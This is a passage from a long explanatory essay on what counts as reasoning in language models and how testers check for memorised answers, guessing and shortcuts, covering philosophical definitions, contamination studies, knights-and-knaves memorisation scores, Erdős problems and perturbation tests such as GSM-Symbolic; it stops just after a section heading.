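One item in Lawrence and Maasch's checklist for researchers is reasonable advice about which systems deserve attention, but it doesn't repair the definition. The item requires "a useful, nontrivial reasoning process beyond standard ML inference", where ML is machine learning. This would exclude the program that prints "4" and probably the word counter. But a lookup-table machine would be extremely useful, and the checklist doesn't specify whether the machine's one rule is trivial. Lawrence and Maasch criticise a rival definition for requiring complexity without saying how much, and "nontrivial" has the same defect. Usefulness also depends on what people want from a machine,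 which can't change what happens inside it.

A definition of reasoning is easier to test against when the rules are specified. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) defines computational reasoning as the faithful, step-by-step execution of rules. In its test, TMBench, a model receives the rules of a Turing machine and reports the result of every step, and these results are compared with the correct sequence. The test clearly measures what the definition describes, but the model never has to decide which rule to use, which is much of the difficulty in finding a proof or making a diagnosis.

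### Slips, competence and partial credit

Suppose a bookkeeper forgets to carry a digit about once in 500 sums. On a literal reading of "not sometimes", she doesn't reason validly about addition, although hardly anyone would call her a zombie. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about reasoning in natural intelligences. That avoids the conclusion about the bookkeeper but doesn't explain why a machine should have to meet a standard that people can't.

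A better answer is that a zombie lacks the mechanisms that valid reasoning needs, while the bookkeeper has one that occasionally fails. Each step is also valid or invalid on its own, so a long sum with one forgotten carry may have nineteen valid steps and one invalid one.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone who can add but sometimes makes mistakes is still competent at addition. Millière and Buckner argue that a language model's performance is at best fallible evidence of its competence. A model may succeed without competence by recalling answers or relying on an irrelevant cue, and it may fail despite competence because something unrelated gets in the way. For example, a model that can add might fail a test that requires answers in Roman numerals.

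If this distinction lets a defender call every wrong answer a slip, no result could count against a machine, so we need separate evidence that an error was a slip. Slips should become rarer when the sums are shorter or the machine has a chance to check its working, and they should have little to do with features that are irrelevant to the rule. If a machine carries correctly in common sums but usually gets carries wrong in rare ones, it probably never had a general rule for carrying.

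People don't behave perfectly by this standard either. Millière and Buckner describe well-established findings that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. People are also better at checking whether a rule has exceptions when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Sensitivity to familiar content is therefore not enough to make something a zombie, but it does mean that a good score on familiar material can make a competence look more general than it is.

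Another option is to grade reasoning instead of passing or failing it. *DAG-Math* (2025) treats a worked solution as a network in which each statement links to those that depend on it. In the problem about the baker's rolls, "7 × 6 = 42" leads to "42 − 5 = 37". A solution is perfect reasoning if it consists of the statements the right answer depends on, each placed after the ones it relies on. If a model also wrote "7 + 6 = 13" and never used it, its solution would not be perfect, even though its answer was right.

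The perfect reasoning rate is how often a model meets this standard. *DAG-Math* also has a more lenient score, which averages the results as the share of statements allowed to be stray rises from none to all. The solution with the useless sum has one stray statement out of three, so it would pass once a third of the statements could be stray. When all of them can be, only the final answer counts.

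These scores are more informative than a count of right answers, but they measure tidiness as well as logic. For Lawrence and Maasch, valid reasoning can include abandoning a dead end, and the stray sum applies a rule correctly. The leniency applies only to the structure of a solution, since they quote the same work as requiring that "operations must be exact". A model that copied a perfect solution from memory would get full marks, because the scores depend only on what it writes.

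### Conforming to a rule and following it

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that it is not obvious what it means to apply one rule and not another. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, the person should have answered 5 to be faithful to what they meant.

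All the person's earlier sums conform to both plus and quus, meaning that they give the answers both rules require. Following a rule takes more than conforming to it, because the rule has to guide the behaviour. Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about the person settles which rule guided them. Saying that they followed a more basic rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can give "counting" a deviant meaning too.

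A real example is an electronic counter with eight binary digits, which can hold numbers only up to 255 and then starts again at 0. It gives 44 as the sum of 200 and 100, but agrees with ordinary addition when the total is 255 or less. One could say that it adds with a fault, or that it does a kind of clock arithmetic perfectly. The circuit diagram shows what the counter will do with every input, which nobody could learn from its past sums alone. But the right description depends on what people built the counter to do. A tester can avoid this problem by naming the rule in advance and treating any departure from it as an error.

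That is harder when the model has to discover the rule from examples. *A2RBench* (2026), a method for generating abstract puzzles, acknowledges that several rules may fit the same examples perfectly. It has models state the rule they inferred and prefers the simplest, judged by the length of the shortest program that would express it. A rule that works but is needlessly complicated or specific counts as inferior, so plus would rank above quus. This is a sensible way to mark answers, but it identifies the rule a model ought to have found. The model may be using a different rule, which may not even be the one it states.

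Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that accepting a rule is also not the same as applying it. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion. Carroll's example comes from Euclid, but the wet streets example works too. The Tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the streets are wet. The Tortoise still asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on for ever.

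The usual lesson is that adding premises can't replace a rule, because something still has to derive the conclusion from the premises. Lawrence and Maasch's definition reflects this by separating rules, which are functions, from the beliefs they act on. If the program about the race had all three premises but only a rule that left its beliefs unchanged, it would never conclude anything. Similarly, a language model that can recite the instructions for carrying a digit has them as text, but it may not apply them when it adds.

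### What a reasoner might need besides rules

Lawrence and Maasch draw on the philosopher John Broome, who describes reasoning in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) as a mental process in which a person follows a rule in working on their attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Broome also holds that reasoning is correct if rationality permits it, even if rationality doesn't require it. This fits Lawrence and Maasch's view that it doesn't matter how a selector chooses among the available rules.

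Like Broome, Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as a process that involves a rule, but they don't require mental attitudes, and they require the rule to be applied exactly rather than followed. For Broome, someone who follows a rule is disposed to do what seems right by it and is open to correction. The bookkeeper who spots her missing carry on a second look was therefore following the rule of addition even when she missed it. Broome's account leaves more room for slips than Lawrence and Maasch's, but it applies only to something that has attitudes and to which things can seem right.

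Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition is more demanding. As Hlobil reports in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, it says that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. This separates inference from cases where one thought merely causes another. If rain always reminds someone of a holiday in Wales, the thought of rain causes the thought of Wales without any inference.

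Carroll's regress also threatens the taking condition. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, it looks like the extra premise that Achilles kept adding, and something still has to get the thinker from there to the conclusion. Wright (2012) thinks the condition should be dropped, and compares inference with rational action instead. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference. Boghossian himself observes that we seem to have no state of taking in quick, effortless cases, such as concluding from the rain that the streets are wet, although an adult could form one.

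Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, try to explain taking without requiring conscious thought. They hold that the core of inference is a "bare inferential transition", a step between sentence-like mental representations guided by a rule built into the system's architecture. On their view, such a step is enough for a thinker to implicitly take the premises to support the conclusion.

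Millière and Buckner point out that if Boghossian is right and language models have no beliefs, then the models don't reason and there is no need to test them. But they add that philosophers disagree about whether the models have beliefs. They also report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find accounts like Boghossian's too intellectual, because they exclude unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. Those critics define reasoning by the kind of computation involved.

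One such approach is that of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that work the same way whatever the content. A network that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has linked particular words. By contrast, *modus ponens* works the same way for rain, races or anything else. A lookup table fails Shea's test because each entry concerns one particular conversation, and we can see this without naming a rule in advance. But passing the test is not sufficient for reasoning, since the program that prints "4" also treats all questions alike. Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for inference that includes animals, which may reason by comparing situations without using sentences or strict logic. According to Millière and Buckner, a language model could meet even this standard only if its internal steps followed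 procedures that generalise, and did not just retrieve memorised answers.

### Reasoning as behaviour

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie use a much less demanding definition. They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and they hold that it can be purely behavioural, with understanding and intention useful but optional. Children learn a good deal of reasoning by copying other people, and most adults don't reason like Aristotle or Newton. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, then use what they have written to test and correct their next steps. Kempt and Lavie admit that an early mistake may spoil everything after it, which can also happen when a person reasons.

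They have a good point about imitation. Simulated addition produces real sums, as in Levesque's adding room, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Lawrence and Maasch could agree if the imitation were exact. The disagreement is about models that imitate the steps well enough to be right most of the time.

The weak point is the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity", which is not purely about behaviour. Block's lookup-table machine also solves problems, but we don't credit it with reasoning because its programmers did the thinking. We know that only because we know how the machine works. Kempt and Lavie qualify their claim: they would call what the models do some kind of reasoning "without any further information about the system". Good performance is then grounds for presuming that a system reasons, but evidence about how it works can overturn that presumption. This seems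 fair, and it is compatible with the existence of reasoning zombies.

### Which systems count

Four of these definitions give very different verdicts on the same systems. The entries for exact application depend on which rule someone has named.

| System | Exact application of a named rule | Bare inferential transitions | Taking Condition | Reasoning as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always prints "4" | Yes for "print 4"; no for arithmetic | No | No | No |
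| Next-word predictor that counts word pairs | Yes for its formulas; no for arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Lookup-table machine | Yes for its table; no for arithmetic | No | No | Yes, unless the credit belongs to its programmers |
| Program that adds column by column | Yes for arithmetic | Only if its numerals count as mental representations | No | Yes, for sums |
| Bookkeeper who sometimes forgets a carry | Yes, except when she slips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
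| Language model that usually adds correctly | Yes for next-word prediction; open for arithmetic | Depends on its mechanism | No, if it has no beliefs | Yes |

Boghossian may best explain what people mean when they say that a person inferred something, but testers have no agreed way to observe whether a machine takes its premises to support its conclusion. The behavioural definition is easy to test, but a machine with enough stored answers would pass. Lawrence and Maasch's definition is the most useful for testing, provided that the tester specifies beforehand the rules, the range of questions and what would count as a slip. For example, the claim that a model applies the rules of addition to whole numbers of up to twenty digits predicts its answer to every such sum, including sums that have never appeared in print, while the claim that it reasons predicts no particular answer to any question.

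## Testing for memorised answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model answer from memory. Researchers have traditionally prevented it by keeping test data separate from training data, but *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) points out that nobody can reasonably do this with trillions of pieces of text, much of it from the web. Testers therefore have to check for contamination afterwards.

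### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers commonly look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and remove any document that has a run of, say, thirteen words in common with a test question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, note that some researchers also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

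An n-gram search misses paraphrases. "A baker fills 7 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5" poses the same problem as "Seven trays hold six rolls apiece, and five rolls go to a customer", but no two consecutive words appear in both. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which rephrased test questions that n-gram searches did not find still affected models' scores. Comparing embeddings catches more paraphrases, but it also flags problems about other bakers with other numbers, which are legitimate practice material. Outsiders can rarely run either search, because the leading developers don't publish their training data.

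### Finishing a truncated question

An outsider can still test whether a model has memorised a question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each question from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed the original question word for word, asking about 2²⁴ as a perfect *n*th power although the prompt doesn't mention 2²⁴, and then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question, about divisors.

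The table shows how often two models, given the first 60 per cent of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. AIME is an American school competition with new problems every year.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 questions but only 2 per cent of the truncated LiveMathBench ones. Since it did so much worse on problems that appeared after its release, a general ability to guess how questions end can't explain its MATH-500 results. These are 2024 models, but Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, which came out in 2025.

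The test shows that a model has seen a question, but not that it relies on memory to answer it, since the model may also be able to work out the answer. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of such reliance in a strange finding from other researchers. Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 rose after training in which their answers were rewarded at random, whether or not they were right.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when they rewarded correct answers, but random rewards brought no reliable improvement. Their explanation is based on how the training method limits each update, which in this case can raise or lower the probability of a piece of text by at most 20 per cent. If the model already gives some text a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can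 reach, so that limit has no effect. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both have an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already nearly sure of, which on a contaminated test includes memorised answers.

This is good evidence that memory inflated the MATH-500 results, but it doesn't show that Qwen could only recall answers. Qwen was more contaminated than Llama, but it was also better at arithmetic. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on the new arithmetic than in the best of sixteen attempts before that training, and Llama did not.

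Asking a model to finish truncated questions can miss contamination too. The model may have learned a question in different wording, or its developer may have trained it not to recite. The test can also give false alarms, because short endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed both models 80 per cent of each LiveMathBench question, each model completed 5 per cent of the questions exactly.

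### Comparing an old test with a new one

Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

A lower score on a new test is weak evidence of memorisation if the new test is harder, so Zhang and colleagues put most of their work into matching GSM1k to GSM8k. The people who wrote the new problems saw examples from GSM8k and had to produce problems with a given number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. When people had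 to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old test and 4.36 from the new one, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 per cent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, though this likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in drops between models. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both tests.

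Even the models whose scores fell were not simply reciting answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6 per cent, but it still solved over half of the new problems. The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

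All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The best already scored over 95 per cent on GSM8k in June 2024, so a gap would be hard to see in newer models on school arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. Even a perfectly matched secret test can't show whether a model works out each problem or recognises its type from thousands of similar ones.

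### Using problems newer than the model

Testers can avoid writing a matched test by using only problems published after the model's training ended. The two AIME rows in the table above are an example, because the 2025 problems came too late for Qwen2.5 to have learned them. Some benchmarks, including LiveMathBench, come in dated versions, so testers can choose one newer than the model.

This check depends on knowing when training ended. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, and outsiders have to trust it. A new competition problem may also be an old one with different names and numbers. A lower score on this year's competition may only mean that the problems were harder. The model also has to work offline, or it could look up newly posted solutions.

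Testers who use randomly generated problems, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, don't need to check whether the problems were published before the model was trained, but they can generate such problems only for tasks where a computer can also work out the right answer.

### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, based a score on the idea of testing with fresh but similar problems. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Zoe says "Leo is a knave" and Leo says "Zoe and I are the same kind". If Leo were a knight, Zoe would be one too, but then her statement would be false, which is impossible. So Leo is a knave, and Zoe, who told the truth about him, is a knight.

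If Zoe's statement is changed to "Leo is a knight", the puzzle is about as hard as before and takes the same kind of reasoning, but both are now knights. A model that had stored the old answer would get the new one wrong. Xie and colleagues' program makes such changes automatically, ensures that the answer changes, and works out the new answer.

Their memorisation score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that it fails after a small change:

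score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, then solves 45 of those 90 after they are changed. Its accuracy is 0.9 and it fails half of the puzzles it had solved, so the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is the share of the 100 puzzles that the model solved originally but not after the change.

A model scores 0 if it solves all the puzzles both before and after they are altered, or if it solves none of them, so the score is useful only alongside the accuracy. Careless mistakes also raise the score. A model that has memorised nothing, but has a 90 per cent chance of solving any puzzle, will fail about a tenth of the altered ones and score about 0.09. Xie and colleagues deal with this by comparing the score on puzzles from the training set with the score on unseen ones.

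Two models from 2024, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, received extra training on these puzzles. Afterwards, the scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on unseen ones, and reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. The models had clearly memorised many of the training puzzles, but they also got better at unseen puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of people. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, and went from solving almost no unseen eight-person puzzles to solving 52 per cent. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it could not have memorised more than a tiny fraction of them.

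Memorisation and generalisation can grow together because the memorisation score multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after a small change. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 per cent of its training puzzles and fails 80 per cent of those after a change, for a score of 0.32. Later it solves 90 per cent and fails half of those after a change. Its score has risen to 0.45, although it now handles small changes better. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama3-8B, whose memorisation score rose during training while the share of solved puzzles it failed after a change fell.

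Llama3-8B also improved on unseen puzzles after training on puzzles whose answers were all wrong. Memorising wrong answers could not have caused this improvement. However, most of the answers were wrong about only some of the people in the puzzle, so the model could have learned from the correct parts.

The score may reflect habits other than memorisation. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as the liars, the models got almost everything wrong, perhaps because so much text presents knights as honourable. These results may not hold for current models. Even in 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 86 per cent of eight-person puzzles, while the next best model solved 11 per cent.

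A later study, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), scored memorisation within the chain of thought instead. On ordinary versions of its tasks, correct answers had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones, at 0.39 and 0.36. On rare versions, wrong answers had the higher scores, at 0.47 compared with 0.44 for correct ones. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that memorisation helps with familiar problems and causes errors on unfamiliar ones.

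### Recalling an answer and recalling a method

Someone who has memorised how to do long division still has to do the division. A contamination check should therefore distinguish a model that has memorised an answer, such as "37", from one that has memorised how to multiply and subtract. Ruis and colleagues looked for this difference in the training data of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, from the Canadian AI company Cohere.

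Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the model's responses. Measuring this exactly would require removing each document in turn and retraining the model to see what changed, which would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one document counted for slightly more or less during training.

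The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never did, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others, and many of the most influential documents explained a method or contained code for it. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many examples rather than retrieving answers.

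This is some of the best evidence against the view that language models only look things up, but it is narrow. The questions were easy, and Ruis and colleagues chose types that the models already answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the study may have missed an influential document that contained an answer. The models are also old, and researchers outside the companies that build leading models can't repeat the experiment on them without their training data. A model that learns from descriptions of a procedure also may not carry it out exactly.

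### Judging skill against prior exposure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a test score means little unless we know how much knowledge and practice went into it. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He imagines a program with a table of video game situations and the right move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, though it would have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

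Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of playing the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. He concludes that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so tests should account for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the test differs from what it has met before.

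Lawrence and Maasch apply this to reasoning and warn that huge amounts of training could produce reasoning zombies with record scores. But learning efficiently is different from reasoning validly. A pocket calculator gets all its arithmetic from its designers and learns nothing, yet it applies the rules exactly. Prior exposure doesn't disqualify a system as a reasoner, but it matters to a tester because it offers another explanation for the right answers.

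Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to hold prior knowledge constant by requiring only basic knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as a sense of objects and number. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Chollet warned that if a test's problems come from a known generator, developers can cheat by producing as much training data as they like. The same could happen with ARC, since developers who know the format can train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and the model would then have practised the kind of puzzle on the test even though each test puzzle was new.

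A score can also depend on the software around the model. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that many of the best reasoning models work inside ordinary software that guides them and checks their outputs. A program that keeps notes for the model, lets it retry or rejects failed attempts can raise the model's score on ARC or any other test without changing the model. In Chollet's view, that software is knowledge its programmers built in. A fair comparison of two models therefore uses the same software for both, and a score for the whole system doesn't measure the model alone.

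### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence against pure recall comes from problems that had no known solution, such as the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and an OpenAI model solved (OpenAI, 2026). The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a better arrangement by rescaling the grid, but the number of pairs still grew only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

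The model proved Erdős wrong by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Although small, this number stays fixed as *n* grows, while the extra part of the exponent in Erdős's arrangement shrinks towards zero. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof that they checked themselves.

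The model had no existing proof to recall, and what it had read would have suggested the wrong answer, since most mathematicians believed the conjecture. But it used existing tools. Erdős's arrangement can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, and used theorems well known to specialists to show that suitable ones exist. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied that branch of mathematics to this problem before.

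A single success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but did not state in its announcement how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an existence proof, meaning they show that AI can make important contributions to mathematics but leave other questions open.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models more systematically. Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, and each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in the proof-checking language Lean. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) runs the test and gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the first results, published in September and covering five systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. By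 late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, but every tested model's published knowledge cutoff predated all of these solutions.

Astra could not have recalled the answers to the two problems it solved, and a lucky guess would not have produced a proof that Lean accepts. Its failure on the other 66 is only weak evidence about whether it reasons, since mathematicians had not solved them either.

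The argument holds only if the problems were really open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it was retrieval. Checking in Lean would not have caught the mistake, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

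Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval suggests that even a new proof may recombine known methods. Mathematicians recombine known methods too, and doing so is valid reasoning if every step is exact. One correct proof is weak evidence that a model's steps are reliably exact, because a model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right would still complete a 200-step proof without an error about 13 per cent of the time.

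## Testing for guesses and shortcuts

A model that has never seen a question can still answer it correctly without working it out. It may guess or rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test set but does not make that answer right.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a test with four options per question. It may know the answers to only 60 questions in every 100, guess the other 40 and get 10 of those right by luck. In general, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest:

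score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *m*

*k* = (score − 1/*m*) ÷ (1 − 1/*m*)

For a score of 70 per cent with four options, *k* is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.60.

The formula assumes blind guessing. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, it has an even chance on the questions it can't answer reliably, and a score of 70 is then consistent with reliably answering only 40 per cent of the questions. The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 100 questions, the margin on a score of 70 grows from about 9 points either way to about 12. The corrected score counts every question the model can answer reliably, however it does so, including from memory or by a shortcut.

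To find out which answers are guesses, a tester can ask each four-option question four times, moving the right option to a different position each time. A model that always favours the second position will be right once. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being right all four times. The test is useful because language models are highly sensitive to the order in which they receive information, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026). But a model that is right all four times may still have been lucky, because it may pick whichever option sounds most plausible, wherever it appears.

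Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so a tester can ask a model the same question twenty times and see how much the answers vary. Answers scattered across the options suggest guessing, but a consistent answer may reflect either knowledge or a preference for that option. Repetition reveals almost nothing if the model is set to choose the most probable piece of text every time.

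Another check replaces the right option with "none of the above". A model that picks the option most like a familiar answer will then be wrong. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues made this change to 68 medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by about 38 for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Both models are now old. The altered questions may also be harder, because the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising a good one.

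### Clever Hans

The standard example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited him to audiences in Berlin in the early 1900s. Von Osten seems to have been sincere, and Hans could answer other people's questions when von Osten was away. In 1904, a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director looked for trickery and found none.

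The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials in which he kept the problems the same but changed whether the questioner knew the answer. In one version, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither knew the total. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when nobody did. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. The sums were no harder in those trials, so Hans must have been getting the answers from the people.

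Pfungst then found the cues. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Most didn't know they were doing it. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose, he could start and stop the tapping without asking anything. This ruled out the possibility that Hans could do sums but became confused when he couldn't see anyone.

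Someone testing a language model can copy both steps. If the right option is usually the longest, the tester can shorten it without changing its meaning and see whether the model still picks it, then lengthen a wrong option and see whether the model switches. The hard part is thinking of the cue, because Pfungst had only a few senses to consider, but a language model may pick up on any regularity in an enormous amount of text.

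### Five ways to change a question

A perturbation test changes a question in a controlled way and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Different changes expose different shortcuts, as the baker problem illustrates. In the original version, the baker fills 7 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5 rolls, which leaves 37.

| Change | Example | Right response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
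| New names and numbers | A florist fills 9 vases with 4 tulips each and sells 3 | 33 | The model stored the answer or depends on the wording |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the trays are older than the others" | 37 | The model uses every number it finds |
| Changed premise | A customer brings back 5 rolls instead of buying them | 47 | The model follows the usual form of such problems |
| Removed premise | The question doesn't give the number of rolls on each tray | There isn't enough information | The model fills in a likely number |
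| Unfamiliar convention | All numbers are in base 9 | 41 | The model's procedure works only in base 10 |

Each test needs a control. A model that has learned to treat questions as flawed might call every problem unsolvable, so a tester who removes premises should mix in complete problems and tell the model that "not enough information" is an allowed answer. The tester should also ask the original question several times, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently will sometimes change its answer after a perturbation too.

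### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of the first two kinds is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

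In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
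|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a question lowered the models' accuracy more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant statements lowered it far more than either, and first showing a model eight solved versions of the same question generally helped little. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching questions to solutions they had seen in training, and hypothesise that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

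The results in the middle column don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o did equally well on the old and new questions, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new ones. Yet *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar's summary of their position for a talk in December 2025, gives swapped numbers as an example of a small change that can make models fail dramatically. Their figures support that for some small models of the time, but not for the best ones.

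### Whether the drops were real

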